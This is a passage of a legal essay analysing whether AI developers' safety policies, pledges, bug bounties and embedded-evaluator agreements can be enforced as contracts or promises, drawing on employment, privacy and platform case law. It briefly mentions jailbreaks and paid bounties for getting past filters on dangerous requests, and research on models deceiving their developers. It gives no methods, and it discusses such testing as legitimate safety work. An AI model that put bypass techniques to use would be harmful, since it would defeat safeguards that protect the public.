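|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reasonable advance notice; Pacific Bell gave at least five months | Employees must learn of the new term and how it affects their existing rights |
| Assent | Continuing to work is enough | The employee must take a further step to agree |
| Consideration | Continued employment is enough | The employer must give something more |
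| Accrued rights | Vested benefits such as pensions survive, but job security isn't one of them | The job security term itself survives until the employee agrees to give it up |

Feldman's reasoning is closer to ordinary contract law, but it is the minority view. Chin counted most of the states that had considered the question as agreeing with California. He also agreed with a dissenter in *Demasse* that an employer gives its staff something of value when it offers continued work instead of cutting back or closing down. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement of Employment Law, which is much the same as California's position, an employer may change a binding policy for the future by giving reasonable advance notice, but may not take away accrued rights, including those based on reasonable reliance.

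Even in Arizona, a safety policy would first have to qualify as a promise. Feldman wrote that a mere description of an employer's present policies is not a promise, and that employers may freely revise most of what they put in handbooks.

### Is a policy on model releases a term of employment?

An AI developer's staff have a respectable argument that its safety policy can be enforced as a promise. The developer competes for people who could easily work elsewhere, and some of them care a great deal about how it handles dangerous models. If it shows recruits the policy, it gets the same benefit that Levin saw in Blue Cross's manual. The policy also partly defines some jobs. The staff who run the evaluations and write the reports may have joined on the understanding that the results would affect the developer's decisions.

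But in the cases that employees won, the employer had promised something about how it would treat them. *Asmus* quotes an earlier California decision that described the theory as one in which an employer "promises to confer a significant benefit on the employee". A promise to hold back a dangerous model benefits the engineer who built it no more than the engineer's neighbors. Mettille could also point to lost wages, which an engineer who keeps their job and salary after the developer releases the model cannot do.

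A court would also have to decide who judges whether the developer has kept its promise. Levin would not let Blue Cross be the sole judge of whether it had just cause, because that would have made the promise worthless. He left the question to the jury. Ryan would have let a jury ask only whether the employer was honestly dissatisfied. If a court applied Levin's approach to a safety policy, a jury could decide whether the safeguards were in fact sufficient, which would be a major change. A California court would more likely follow *Mattei v. Hopper* and ask only whether the developer had acted in good faith.

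Levin did accept that employers may set their own standards, as long as they apply them consistently. He thought an employer that enforced a rule only when convenient had no real rule. He was writing about rules for workers, but if a developer held three models to its own pass mark and waived it for the fourth, staff could make a similar argument, which a jury could understand without knowing anything about AI.

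A court would probably treat a clause about releasing models as part of how the developer runs its business, not as a term of its engineers' employment. Clauses that give something to staff are more likely to count as employment terms. One example is staff access to Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. The company narrowed that access in July 2026, and someone who lost it could argue that the company took away something it had promised specifically to employees. But in California that person would still have to overcome *Asmus*, and access to future reports doesn't look like a vested benefit.

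### Someone hired under an earlier version

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025, when its policy still included the commitment to pause, and a court accepted that the commitment was a term of employment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not include that commitment.

Under *Asmus*, Anthropic could easily show that it had kept the commitment for a reasonable time, since it did so for 29 months. Reasonable notice might be harder to show, because Pacific Bell gave its managers several months, while Anthropic undertakes only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If Anthropic told its staff no earlier than that, a court could hold that the old commitment continued for some weeks or months, and the engineer would have to show that Anthropic broke it during that time. No benefit had vested,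 because the engineer had not earned a pause the way people earn a pension.

The result would probably be the same under Arizona law, even if the engineer argued that nobody had asked for their agreement. ITT's workers already had their seniority rights when ITT gave itself the power to amend. Anthropic's policy included an amendment procedure from the start, so the engineer accepted a promise that the company could change.

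The engineer would have a better claim if the company had broken the old version while it was still in force, because Levin wrote that employees could expect an employer to apply whatever policies it had at the time. If a developer promised to test its models but secretly released an untested one in December, deleting the promise in February would not help it.

Reliance leads to a similar result. Suppose that, because of the developer's safety policy, the engineer had turned down a job paying $80,000 a year more, and the developer dropped the policy after eighteen months. The engineer has given up $120,000, but the developer kept its promise for that time, so the engineer got what the money was for and is now free to leave. If the developer had instead secretly broken the policy after six months, the engineer would have given up pay for nothing over the next twelve and could reasonably claim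 $80,000. An email to the other employer explaining the refusal would help prove that the policy was the reason for it.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is processing power, which in practice means time on expensive chips. In the same announcement, OpenAI invited machine learning researchers to switch to this work and join the team.

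That comes closer to an offer than almost anything in a safety policy. OpenAI gave a percentage, a baseline and a period, and asked for a specific act, taking the job. The compute was also a working condition for the people who took the job, since they couldn't run large experiments without chips.

Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups.

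A researcher who had left a better-paid job to join would have a sympathetic case, but OpenAI has several good replies. It never explained how it would measure the 20 percent or spread the compute over the four years, and people on the team were apparently unsure. The four years don't end until July 2027. The researcher could argue that OpenAI gave up on the pledge when it disbanded the team, but OpenAI could count alignment work elsewhere in the company. The 20 percent also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which is small by its current standards, so it could probably still meet the pledge at little expense.

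It is also unclear whom OpenAI made the promise to, because it dedicated the compute to a research problem, not to the members of a team. A judge might find that the researchers had no more right to it than anyone else who wanted the problem solved. But OpenAI used the pledge to recruit them and had good reason to expect that they would change jobs because of it. Promissory estoppel therefore fits better than contract, and the claim would be for what the researcher gave up by moving, not for the value of the compute that OpenAI failed to provide.

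### The Charter as a recruiting tool

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, raises the same question about recruitment. In it, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI's nonprofit parent should keep control of the business, and described how leaders had used the Charter and the nonprofit structure to attract staff and persuade them to stay.

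The brief would help an employee suing on a promise. A company that brought up a document while recruiting would find it hard to deny that it expected recruits to rely on it. Former staff could also testify to how seriously OpenAI took the Charter, much as the journalists in Dan Cohen's case testified about promises to sources.

But the signatories were arguing about who should control OpenAI, not claiming lost pay. Their account is also better evidence that people relied on the Charter than that OpenAI promised them anything definite in it. Pettit observed that once courts stop asking what the other side promised in return, the crucial question is whether the first side made a promise at all. OpenAI left the details of stopping and assisting to case-by-case agreements. The Minnesota bank presumably also wanted its staff to feel good about working there when it wrote about job security, but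 Simonett held that what it wrote offered them nothing.

### Anthropic's promise to staff who report violations

Anthropic has made a promise that looks much more like the ones in the handbook cases. In December 2025 it published its internal whistleblowing policy, which covers reports of violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy and includes protection against retaliation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, explains that the policy is for individuals working for Anthropic who suspect that the company isn't complying with the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a separate list of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes an anonymous channel for such reports, alongside an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for general concerns.

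Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and to the public on March 24. The revision added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Suppose an Anthropic employee reports on Monday that the company skipped an evaluation, and the company fires them on Friday for reporting it. The promise not to retaliate was addressed to staff and limits the company's power to dismiss them, so it falls within section 2.05 of the Restatement of Employment Law. The employee could argue that they accepted by continuing to work under the policy, as Mettille did. Reporting is an even better candidate for acceptance, because the company asks for reports and benefits from them. Withdrawing the policy on Wednesday shouldn't matter, since the employee had already done what the company asked.

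The loss is also easy to calculate. It would include salary and perhaps shares the employee was about to receive. The Michigan court decided Toussaint's case together with Walter Ebling's. Ebling, a marketing director, lost a valuable stock option when his employer fired him before his third anniversary there, and the jury awarded him $300,000.

If the employee had signed an at-will offer letter, Anthropic's lawyers would first cite *Guz* and *Dore* and argue that no unsigned policy could override it. The employee would answer that this promise is in writing, not a vague understanding, and that it rules out only one reason for dismissal. The employee seems to have the better argument, but a court might disagree, particularly if the letter also had an entire-agreement clause, which excludes promises made outside the signed document. In some cases a whistleblower statute would protect the employee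 regardless of the contract.

The company would probably also claim that it fired the employee for poor work. Under *Toussaint*, a jury may decide what the real reason was, and a dismissal four days after a report would look suspicious.

An employee who won would get lost pay and perhaps the job back, but the court would have no reason to order the evaluation the company had skipped. The employee's protection also depends on what the safety policy requires. Since the February 2026 rewrite, an employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused is often complaining about a decision the policy allows, and a policy for reporting violations may not cover that complaint.

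## Customers and users: privacy policies, platform safety statements and signed terms

For customers, the nearest equivalent to the handbook cases is a series of lawsuits over online privacy policies, though these are less helpful to them. Privacy policies have a lot in common with safety policies. A company writes its privacy policy without negotiating, posts it on its website, mixes promises with descriptions and usually keeps the right to change it, and hardly any customers read it.

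### Airlines that gave away passenger data

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NASA asked Northwest Airlines for passenger data to use in airline security research. Northwest handed over names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries without telling the passengers. Northwest had written in its privacy policy, quoted in the 2004 article *The value of privacy policies*, that it gave car rental agencies, hotels and other third parties "only the relevant information required" to arrange a customer's trip. Passengers filed eight class actions.

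A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the contract claim in June 2004. It held that the policy was not a unilateral contract, because the wording let Northwest decide which information was "relevant" and who needed it. The passengers also alleged that they had relied on the policy, but not that they had read it, so they hadn't shown that they accepted any offer.

Chief Judge Hovland of the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota came to the same conclusion in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), reasoning that "broad statements of company policy" don't generally support contract claims. The passengers didn't claim to have visited Northwest's website, and they hadn't identified a loss. Lawyers often cite *Dyer*, but it is a weak precedent because the passengers never responded to Northwest's argument about the contract claim and had asked to drop that claim before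 Hovland ruled.

JetBlue had made a firmer promise, that it would not share customers' personal or financial information with third parties. In September 2002, JetBlue and a data company transferred about five million passenger records to Torch Concepts, a defense subcontractor that wanted to predict who might threaten military bases. A federal agency had asked, but not ordered, JetBlue to cooperate. A year later JetBlue's chief executive acknowledged that the transfer had violated the privacy policy. Passengers sued for at least $1,000 each.

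In *In Re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, JetBlue argued that its policy was a separate web page that customers could ignore when they bought a ticket. Judge Amon saw no persuasive reason why passengers who relied on the policy when booking could not have formed a contract at that point. Unlike the Minnesota court, Amon accepted a general allegation of reliance, because relying on a policy implies knowing about it, and left the question of who had actually read it for later.

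The passengers still lost, because contract law compensates only economic losses. When Amon pressed their lawyer to name one, the lawyer suggested the loss of privacy, and then perhaps the "economic value" of the passengers' information. Amon replied that the passengers had expected a flight and confidentiality, not payment for their data. If JetBlue had refused to hand over the records, it is very unlikely that Torch would have offered to buy them from each passenger.

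Someone who pays for a chatbot would have the same trouble proving a loss if the developer skipped a safety test it had promised and nothing went wrong. The customer's best argument, which JetBlue's passengers didn't make, is that an untested model is worth less than a tested one. If a tested model is worth $20 a month and an untested one $15, a customer who paid for the first and got the second has lost $5 a month. But the customer would need evidence that buyers pay more for testing, such as a cheaper untested version on the market. A business that spends money because of the promise, as the hospital group did, could prove its loss more easily.

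### Counting the cases

*Dyer* and *JetBlue* differ on whether a privacy policy can be a contract, and the American Law Institute had to decide which one reflected the law when it wrote a new Restatement on consumer contracts. In 2012 it appointed three law professors as reporters, meaning drafters. They gathered every decision they could find on the question, including unpublished ones, and coded each for outcome, reasons and influence on other courts.

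The reporters found 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015. In 24 of them, a consumer tried to enforce a company's policy. In 22, a company used its own policy as a defense, arguing that the consumer had agreed to it. The other five concerned consent under a statute. By the reporters' count, courts recognized the policy as a contract in 35 cases and held in five that it was not a contract. In the remaining 11, the courts did not enforce the policy for some other reason, such as a lack of damages.

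In *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, Klass tried and failed to reproduce these results from a partly coded list that the reporters had supplied. Klass counted only decisions that addressed whether the policy was part of the contract, and found 15. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Klass Paper Critiques Restatement of Consumer Contracts Treatment of Privacy Policies*, all of them came from trial courts and the ratio was slightly under three to one. That implies a split of eleven to four.

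| | The reporters | Klass |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions examined | 51 | The same 51 |
| Decisions that settle the question | 40 | 15 |
| Contract or not | 35 to 5 | Slightly under 3 to 1 |
| Cases where the company used its policy as a defense | Can count as recognizing a contract | Concern consent under other areas of law |
| Trend | Increasingly toward contract | Mostly before 2010, with a slight reversal afterward |

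Much of the disagreement is about cases in which the company raised the user's consent as a defense. If a user complains that a website tracked them and the company replies that they consented, the court asks whether the consent was sufficient under a privacy statute or tort law. The court can find that it was without deciding whether the user could have sued the company for breaking the policy. Klass also noted that two-thirds of the 51 decisions were on motions to dismiss, where a judge only decides whether a case may continue.

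Other scholars then checked two of the Restatement's larger studies, one on changes to contracts and one on terms that customers accept with a click. *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts* reports that they recoded 186 cases without looking at the reporters' answers and found nearly two-thirds of the cases on changes to contracts irrelevant.

Steven Weise, a lawyer at Proskauer, defended the project in The ALI Adviser. He objected that Klass had criticized an old draft, which the reporters had since rewritten to make clear that a privacy policy is a contract only if it meets the usual requirements for one. He also thought the exact ratio didn't matter, because both counts supported the same conclusion.

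Klass's count is the more convincing of the two, because decisions that never reached the question are poor evidence of how courts answer it. But Weise is right that Klass also found more courts in favor than against. The final 2024 Restatement relies on a different set of cases. Its notes, quoted in Kar and Yu's *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy* (2025), count 48 cases from 2004 to 2021 in which consumers sued for breach of a privacy policy. This set at least leaves out cases in which companies used the policy as a defense.

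Under the same notes, a company's "general statements of policy" should not count as contracts, but a notice that tries to create rights and obligations through the customer's consent generally should. A company writes a privacy policy partly because it wants customers' permission to use their data. An AI developer doesn't need its customers' permission to test a model or hold it back, so it has no reason to ask them to agree to its safety policy. Most of that policy would therefore count as general statements, which would hurt anyone suing over it.

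Customers can fairly object to being told that they should have read the policy. Courts routinely hold people to terms they clicked on without reading. Kar and Yu quote a federal judge who wrote that California law made the court "pretend" that Facebook's users had read its terms, although everyone knew that almost none had. If a company can enforce terms its customers didn't read, it seems unfair that it can escape its own promises because they didn't read those either. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim* also took the view that it didn't matter that JetBlue's passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy. But Facebook's users had at least clicked to accept something, and a safety policy that a customer has neither read nor clicked on is harder to describe as part of any agreement.

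Kar and Yu propose that courts ask what the company and the customer both actually understood, and disregard the unread text. That approach could help a customer who saw a clear sentence about testing on a developer's sales page, but not a customer who later found a useful clause deep in a long policy.

### Promises about safety on Yahoo, Yolo and Grindr

Lawsuits against online platforms show more clearly where courts draw the line between a promise and a reassuring description. These cases involve Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating a website or app as the publisher of what its users post. Because most claims about harmful posts depend on treating the platform that way, users have looked for other grounds to sue, such as a broken promise.

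Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted nude images of her on a fake Yahoo profile. Yahoo's director of communications told Barnes by phone that she would personally see to the profile's removal, but nothing happened. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked Barnes's claim that Yahoo had handled the removal carelessly, since removing posts is what publishers do. But it let her claim for promissory estoppel continue. As Kachmar (2009) explains, the court based Yahoo's duty on an enforceable promise, not on its role as a publisher. The Digital Media Law Project records that the trial court refused to dismiss the promissory estoppel claim in December 2009.

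Litigation and Trial's *Barnes v. Yahoo Round Up* (2009) collects early reactions to the case. One worry was that websites could be liable if they tried to help people but not if they turned them away. The lawyer Evan Brown expected careful companies to say less to people who complained. But the legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that Yahoo's potential liability came from specific promises to Barnes, not from a general policy on removing posts. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made much the same distinction in another case soon afterward, writing in *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Briefing* that a contract claim based on a general content policy bore "little or no resemblance" to Barnes's claim.

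The Ninth Circuit refined its Section 230 test in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which Facebook users sued over scam advertisements. A court now asks where the company's duty comes from and what it requires the company to do. Section 230 blocks the claim if the duty comes from being a publisher, or if the company could perform it only by moderating what users post. A duty that comes from a contract or a promise passes the first part of the test.

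Two months later the court applied the test to Yolo, an anonymous messaging app for Snapchat users that was popular with teenagers. Yolo told new users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had about ten million active users and at most ten staff. Four minors received many abusive messages, and one of the four asked Yolo to unmask the senders but got no reply. Three of them sued, along with the family of the fourth, who had died by suicide. According to the complaint, Yolo never unmasked anyone.

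In *Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims that Yolo's app was defective but allowed those for misrepresentation. Judge Siler wrote that Section 230 does not protect companies "from breaking their promises", even promises about moderation. That is hard to reconcile with the second part of the *Calise* test, since banning abusive users looks a lot like moderation. Siler answered that moderation was only one way for Yolo to keep its promise.

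The decision let the families' claims proceed, but the claims were for deception, so the families still had to prove that Yolo had misled them. Siler also suggested that Yolo could argue that it had not meant users to rely on the statements, or that it had been warning the bullies rather than promising anything to their victims. An AI developer could try the second argument if it had written that it bans people who use its models to build weapons, since that statement is most naturally read as a warning to those people.

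Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, described itself as "designed to create a safe and secure environment for its users". A boy in Canada joined at 15 after stating that he was over 18, and alleged that four men he met through the app raped him. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked all his state-law claims. The court said that Grindr's statement about safety was "not a specific promise, but a description of its moderation policy", and that it was in any case too general to enforce.

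For AI customers, the immunity is probably the less important part of these cases. Section 230 covers content that comes from someone else, and the Ninth Circuit has held that a company loses the protection for content it helped to create. A developer would find it awkward to argue that it had no part in its own model's output. A promise to test a model before release has even less to do with publishing other people's posts. But Ikuta's last point doesn't depend on Section 230, so a court could use it against any customer who sues because a developer wrote that it "develops AI safely" or "takes safety seriously".

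Yolo's statements were specific, and Yolo showed them to every new user inside the app. Safety policies seldom have both features. OpenAI's sentence about not deploying very capable models until it has built safeguards is fairly specific, but OpenAI addressed it to the world in a policy document. AI developers are more likely to make a Yolo-style promise in the product itself. Suppose a chatbot company tells parents, when they set up an account for a child, that it will alert them if the child writes about self-harm. If the company has never built the alert, the parents are in much the same position as Yolo's users, because they can show that the company promised them something specific and that they made a decision because of it.

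### What the signed terms do to a promise

Even a specific promise may be unenforceable because of the contract the customer accepts. Delta Air Lines wrote in its privacy policy that the policy "is not a contract" and creates no legal rights or duties. A traveler named McGarry sued after a data breach. Manatt's *Court Holds Delta's Privacy Policy Isn't a Contract* reports that McGarry tried to overcome this disclaimer by arguing that the policy, the ticket and Delta's contract of carriage were interconnected. The court disagreed. It dismissed the contract claim but let McGarry file an amended complaint, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Do We Have a Contract*.

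A developer can get much the same protection from an entire-agreement clause in its terms of service as from a disclaimer in its safety policy, which journalists would notice. The clause makes the signed document the whole agreement. It works with the parol evidence rule, which stops people who have put their final agreement in writing from using earlier statements to add to it or contradict it.

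Suppose a developer's salesperson emails the company's safety policy to a customer, who later signs the company's terms. If those terms contain an entire-agreement clause and don't mention the safety policy, the policy is probably not part of the contract, even if it was the reason the customer signed. Promissory estoppel is also harder to establish, because the developer will argue that nobody can reasonably rely on an earlier promise after agreeing that earlier promises don't count.

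That argument is fairer to a company with lawyers than to a person signing up for a chatbot. Klass (2017) wrote in *The Restatement of Consumer Contracts and Quantitative Caselaw Studies* that the logic of the parol evidence rule "falls apart" when everyone knows that one side hasn't read the document. Klass supported three sections of the draft Restatement that would have limited how far a business can use standard terms to exclude everything else. An entire-agreement clause also doesn't usually block a fraud claim, and it has no effect on a state attorney general's suit under consumer-protection law.

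The clause doesn't exclude documents that the signed terms name and make part of the agreement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. In California the reference must be clear, and the other side must be able to find the document easily. A developer may well incorporate its usage policy, which restricts customers, but it has less reason to incorporate its safety policy, which restricts the developer itself. A customer can check which documents the terms name, since a link on the same website may not be enough.

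Incorporation can also hold a company to an old version of its policy after the policy changes. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a professor who bred strawberries had signed a patent agreement that referred to the university's patent policy, which gave inventors half of the net royalties. The university later reduced the share. A California appeals court held that the agreement incorporated the old policy, so the university still owed the professor half. A customer whose contract incorporated a particular version of a safety policy could make the same argument, unless the contract also let the developer change the policy.

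Most standard software terms also limit how much a customer can recover. They commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. Under such a cap, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a business that pays $2 million a year and loses $9 million because of a broken promise could recover at most $2 million. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury but can generally limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, even a deliberate one.

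Kar and Yu add that online terms often require arbitration, a private hearing with no jury and usually no class action. Few people would go to arbitration for $240.

### How a large buyer could write the policy into its contract

A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI can negotiate instead of accepting the standard terms, and can turn parts of a safety policy into ordinary contractual duties. It would then not need to argue unilateral contract or promissory estoppel to enforce those parts, because it would have a signed promise and would be paying for it.

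The clause "The developer maintains a safety policy, available on its website" only describes a fact. "The developer will follow its safety policy, as amended from time to time" is a promise, but the developer can change it by amending the policy. A better clause would be "The developer will follow version 3 of its safety policy, attached as Exhibit B, until this agreement ends." Even that clause brings in all the policy's vague words, so the bank would want to address the main weaknesses individually.

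| Weakness of the published policy | Term the bank could ask for |
|---|---|
| The developer can amend it | Changes that reduce protection don't apply to the bank without its written consent |
| The developer judges its own safeguards | A named outside tester applies an agreed pass mark |
| The bank can't see a breach | The developer certifies each new version and reports a failed or skipped test within five days |
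| The bank's loss is hard to prove | The developer pays an agreed sum for each untested version it supplies |
| The standard terms exclude or cap the claim | The attached policy overrides the standard terms, and a higher cap applies to breaches of it |
| A court is unlikely to order a withdrawal | The bank may keep using the last tested version for six months, or leave with a refund |

With an agreed sum, which lawyers call liquidated damages, the bank wouldn't have to prove how much it had lost, the problem that defeated JetBlue's passengers. California courts generally enforce such sums between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed. A month's fees for each untested version would probably be acceptable if the bank could show that doing its own check of the model would cost about that much. A sum of $100 million would look like a penalty.

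Buyers can bargain quite effectively for promises about the models they use themselves, but much less effectively for a promise to keep a dangerous model off the market. A developer might agree not to send the bank's requests to an untested model, because it can do that without changing its plans for other customers. It would be far more reluctant to let one bank veto its worldwide releases. Even if the developer agreed, the bank would struggle to show how a release to other customers had harmed it.

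The bank's own customers would normally get no rights from any of this, because they could sue the developer only as third-party beneficiaries, and commercial contracts often state that there are none.

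## Researchers and governments: public pledges and negotiated agreements

A bank can bargain over a safety policy because the developer wants its money. Researchers usually pay nothing, but they find flaws that a developer's own staff have missed, and developers openly ask for their help. Governments can regulate developers, who would often prefer that they didn't. AI companies have made public pledges to both researchers and governments, and since late 2025 they have also negotiated agreements with both.

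### Bug bounties and safe harbors

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* has nearly all the features of an offer that the company's safety policy lacks. OpenAI writes, "We invite you to report vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and it rewards those who do through a bug bounty program with detailed rules. A reader can tell whom OpenAI is addressing, what it wants and what it will give in return.

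Anthropic runs similar programs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Some cover its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also gives an email address for reporting "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise anything in return just by giving an address, so a report sent there is probably a gift.

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a way past its filters on nerve agents, and a researcher who has followed the rules submits one on Friday. The developer owes the money even if it cancels the program on Monday. If it cancels on Thursday, the day before the submission, when the researcher has already been searching for two months, it is less clear whether it owes the money. The researcher would argue that searching was the start of performance, so the developer could no longer withdraw. The developer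 would reply that it had asked for a report, and that the search was only preparation. Bounty rules also tend to let the developer decide whether a report qualifies and how much to pay, though under *Mattei* it would have to decide honestly.

A research safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a product in good faith. Researchers want one because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes unauthorized access to computers, and many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. In a typical clause, the company promises to treat research that follows its rules as authorized and not to sue over it. The researcher accepts the offer by testing within the rules and reporting the results.

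This promise is unusually easy to enforce because the researcher would use it as a defense. A researcher sued by the developer only has to point to the promise and show that they followed its rules, whereas a customer who sues over a skipped test has to prove a loss. The word "authorized" helps even if there is no contract, since the statute covers only unauthorized access. But the promise binds only the company that made it, so prosecutors can ignore it, as can other companies whose systems the researcher accesses.

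In 2024 Shayne Longpre and a large group of co-authors proposed a broader safe harbor for AI research. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security research, such as breaking into other people's accounts, and often left out research on what a model could be made to write. The group wanted developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research and not to suspend their accounts for it. The promise not to suspend accounts would be harder to enforce in court, because a researcher who loses a $20-a-month account has lost very little money and would mainly want a judge to order the developer to restore it.

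Researchers still depend heavily on what companies choose to promise. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have protected some of their work. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed standard reports of AI flaws and disclosure programs that cover more than security. Anthropic's bounties for finding weaknesses in its classifiers partly provide the broader kind of disclosure program, because they pay for evidence about the model's behavior.

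### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded on September 12 by pledging "employee level" access for outside researchers. Both men made their pledges to the world at large. Over the next two months the companies signed agreements with particular evaluators, and these are ordinary bilateral contracts.

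In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ because each group negotiated its own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a similar partnership with the consulting firm Accenture and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

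Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, described its arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
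| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the developer may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
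| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

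The right to remove information can matter a great deal. In November, METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is sensible, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

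Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has consideration even though Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI gets an assessment and some control over confidential information, and Transluce gets access it could not have had otherwise. If OpenAI locked the team out in the second week, Transluce would have a good claim for breach, but its damages might amount to only a few weeks of salaries. Transluce's more useful rights are to take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, and to tell the public what OpenAI refused.

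None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release or sue because the developer has broken its safety policy. But the agreements could help other claimants. Most people who might sue over a skipped test have no way of learning that the developer skipped it, and Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company "is keeping its safety commitments". An employee or customer could base a claim on an evaluator's published report and then ask a court to order the developer to hand over the evidence behind it.

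OpenAI's agreements also show how little a public pledge may be worth compared with a signed contract. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that they did not meet the pledge.

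Probably no one could sue over the difference. Altman didn't name an evaluator or, apparently, a starting date. A nonprofit that had hired three people in September to prepare for the work could show reliance, but OpenAI never said it would choose that nonprofit. The evaluators it did choose agreed to less than Altman had pledged. OpenAI may still keep the pledge, since Transluce has agreed with the company "that we intend to follow up in early 2027" with broader access. But a court would be very unlikely to enforce that agreement, because it states only an intention and leaves the details open.

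### Ypsilanti Township and General Motors

Governments have also acted on companies' public statements. Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, where General Motors had two plants, persuaded a judge to hold the company to what it had said.

From the mid-1970s the township gave GM eleven tax abatements under a state law meant to create and keep jobs. Three were for Willow Run, a car plant with more than 4,000 workers. In 1984 the township agreed to halve GM's personal property tax on a $175 million investment for twelve years. For a factory, this is mostly a tax on machinery. In October 1988 GM applied for the same terms on another $75 million it planned to spend on equipment to build a new car, the Chevrolet Caprice.

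At the public hearing, plant manager Harvey Williams described the changes to the paint shop and the assembly line. He added that, with "favorable market demand", the completed project would allow Willow Run to "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees". The township board approved the abatement unanimously.

In December 1991 GM announced that it would move the work to its plant in Arlington, Texas, citing record losses and poor sales. It had projected sales of 330,000 Caprices a year, but by late 1991 they had fallen below 100,000. The township sued the following April, and the county joined the suit.

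After a trial, Judge Donald Shelton ruled in February 1993 that neither the tax law nor the application had created a contract. But because GM had made similar presentations for years whenever it wanted an abatement, Shelton took Williams's statement as a promise that, if the township granted the abatement, GM would build the Caprice at Willow Run and not transfer the work elsewhere. Shelton wrote that GM had "lulled the people of the Ypsilanti area into giving up millions" in taxes they needed for schools and basic services. He applied promissory estoppel and ordered GM not to move production to any other plant.

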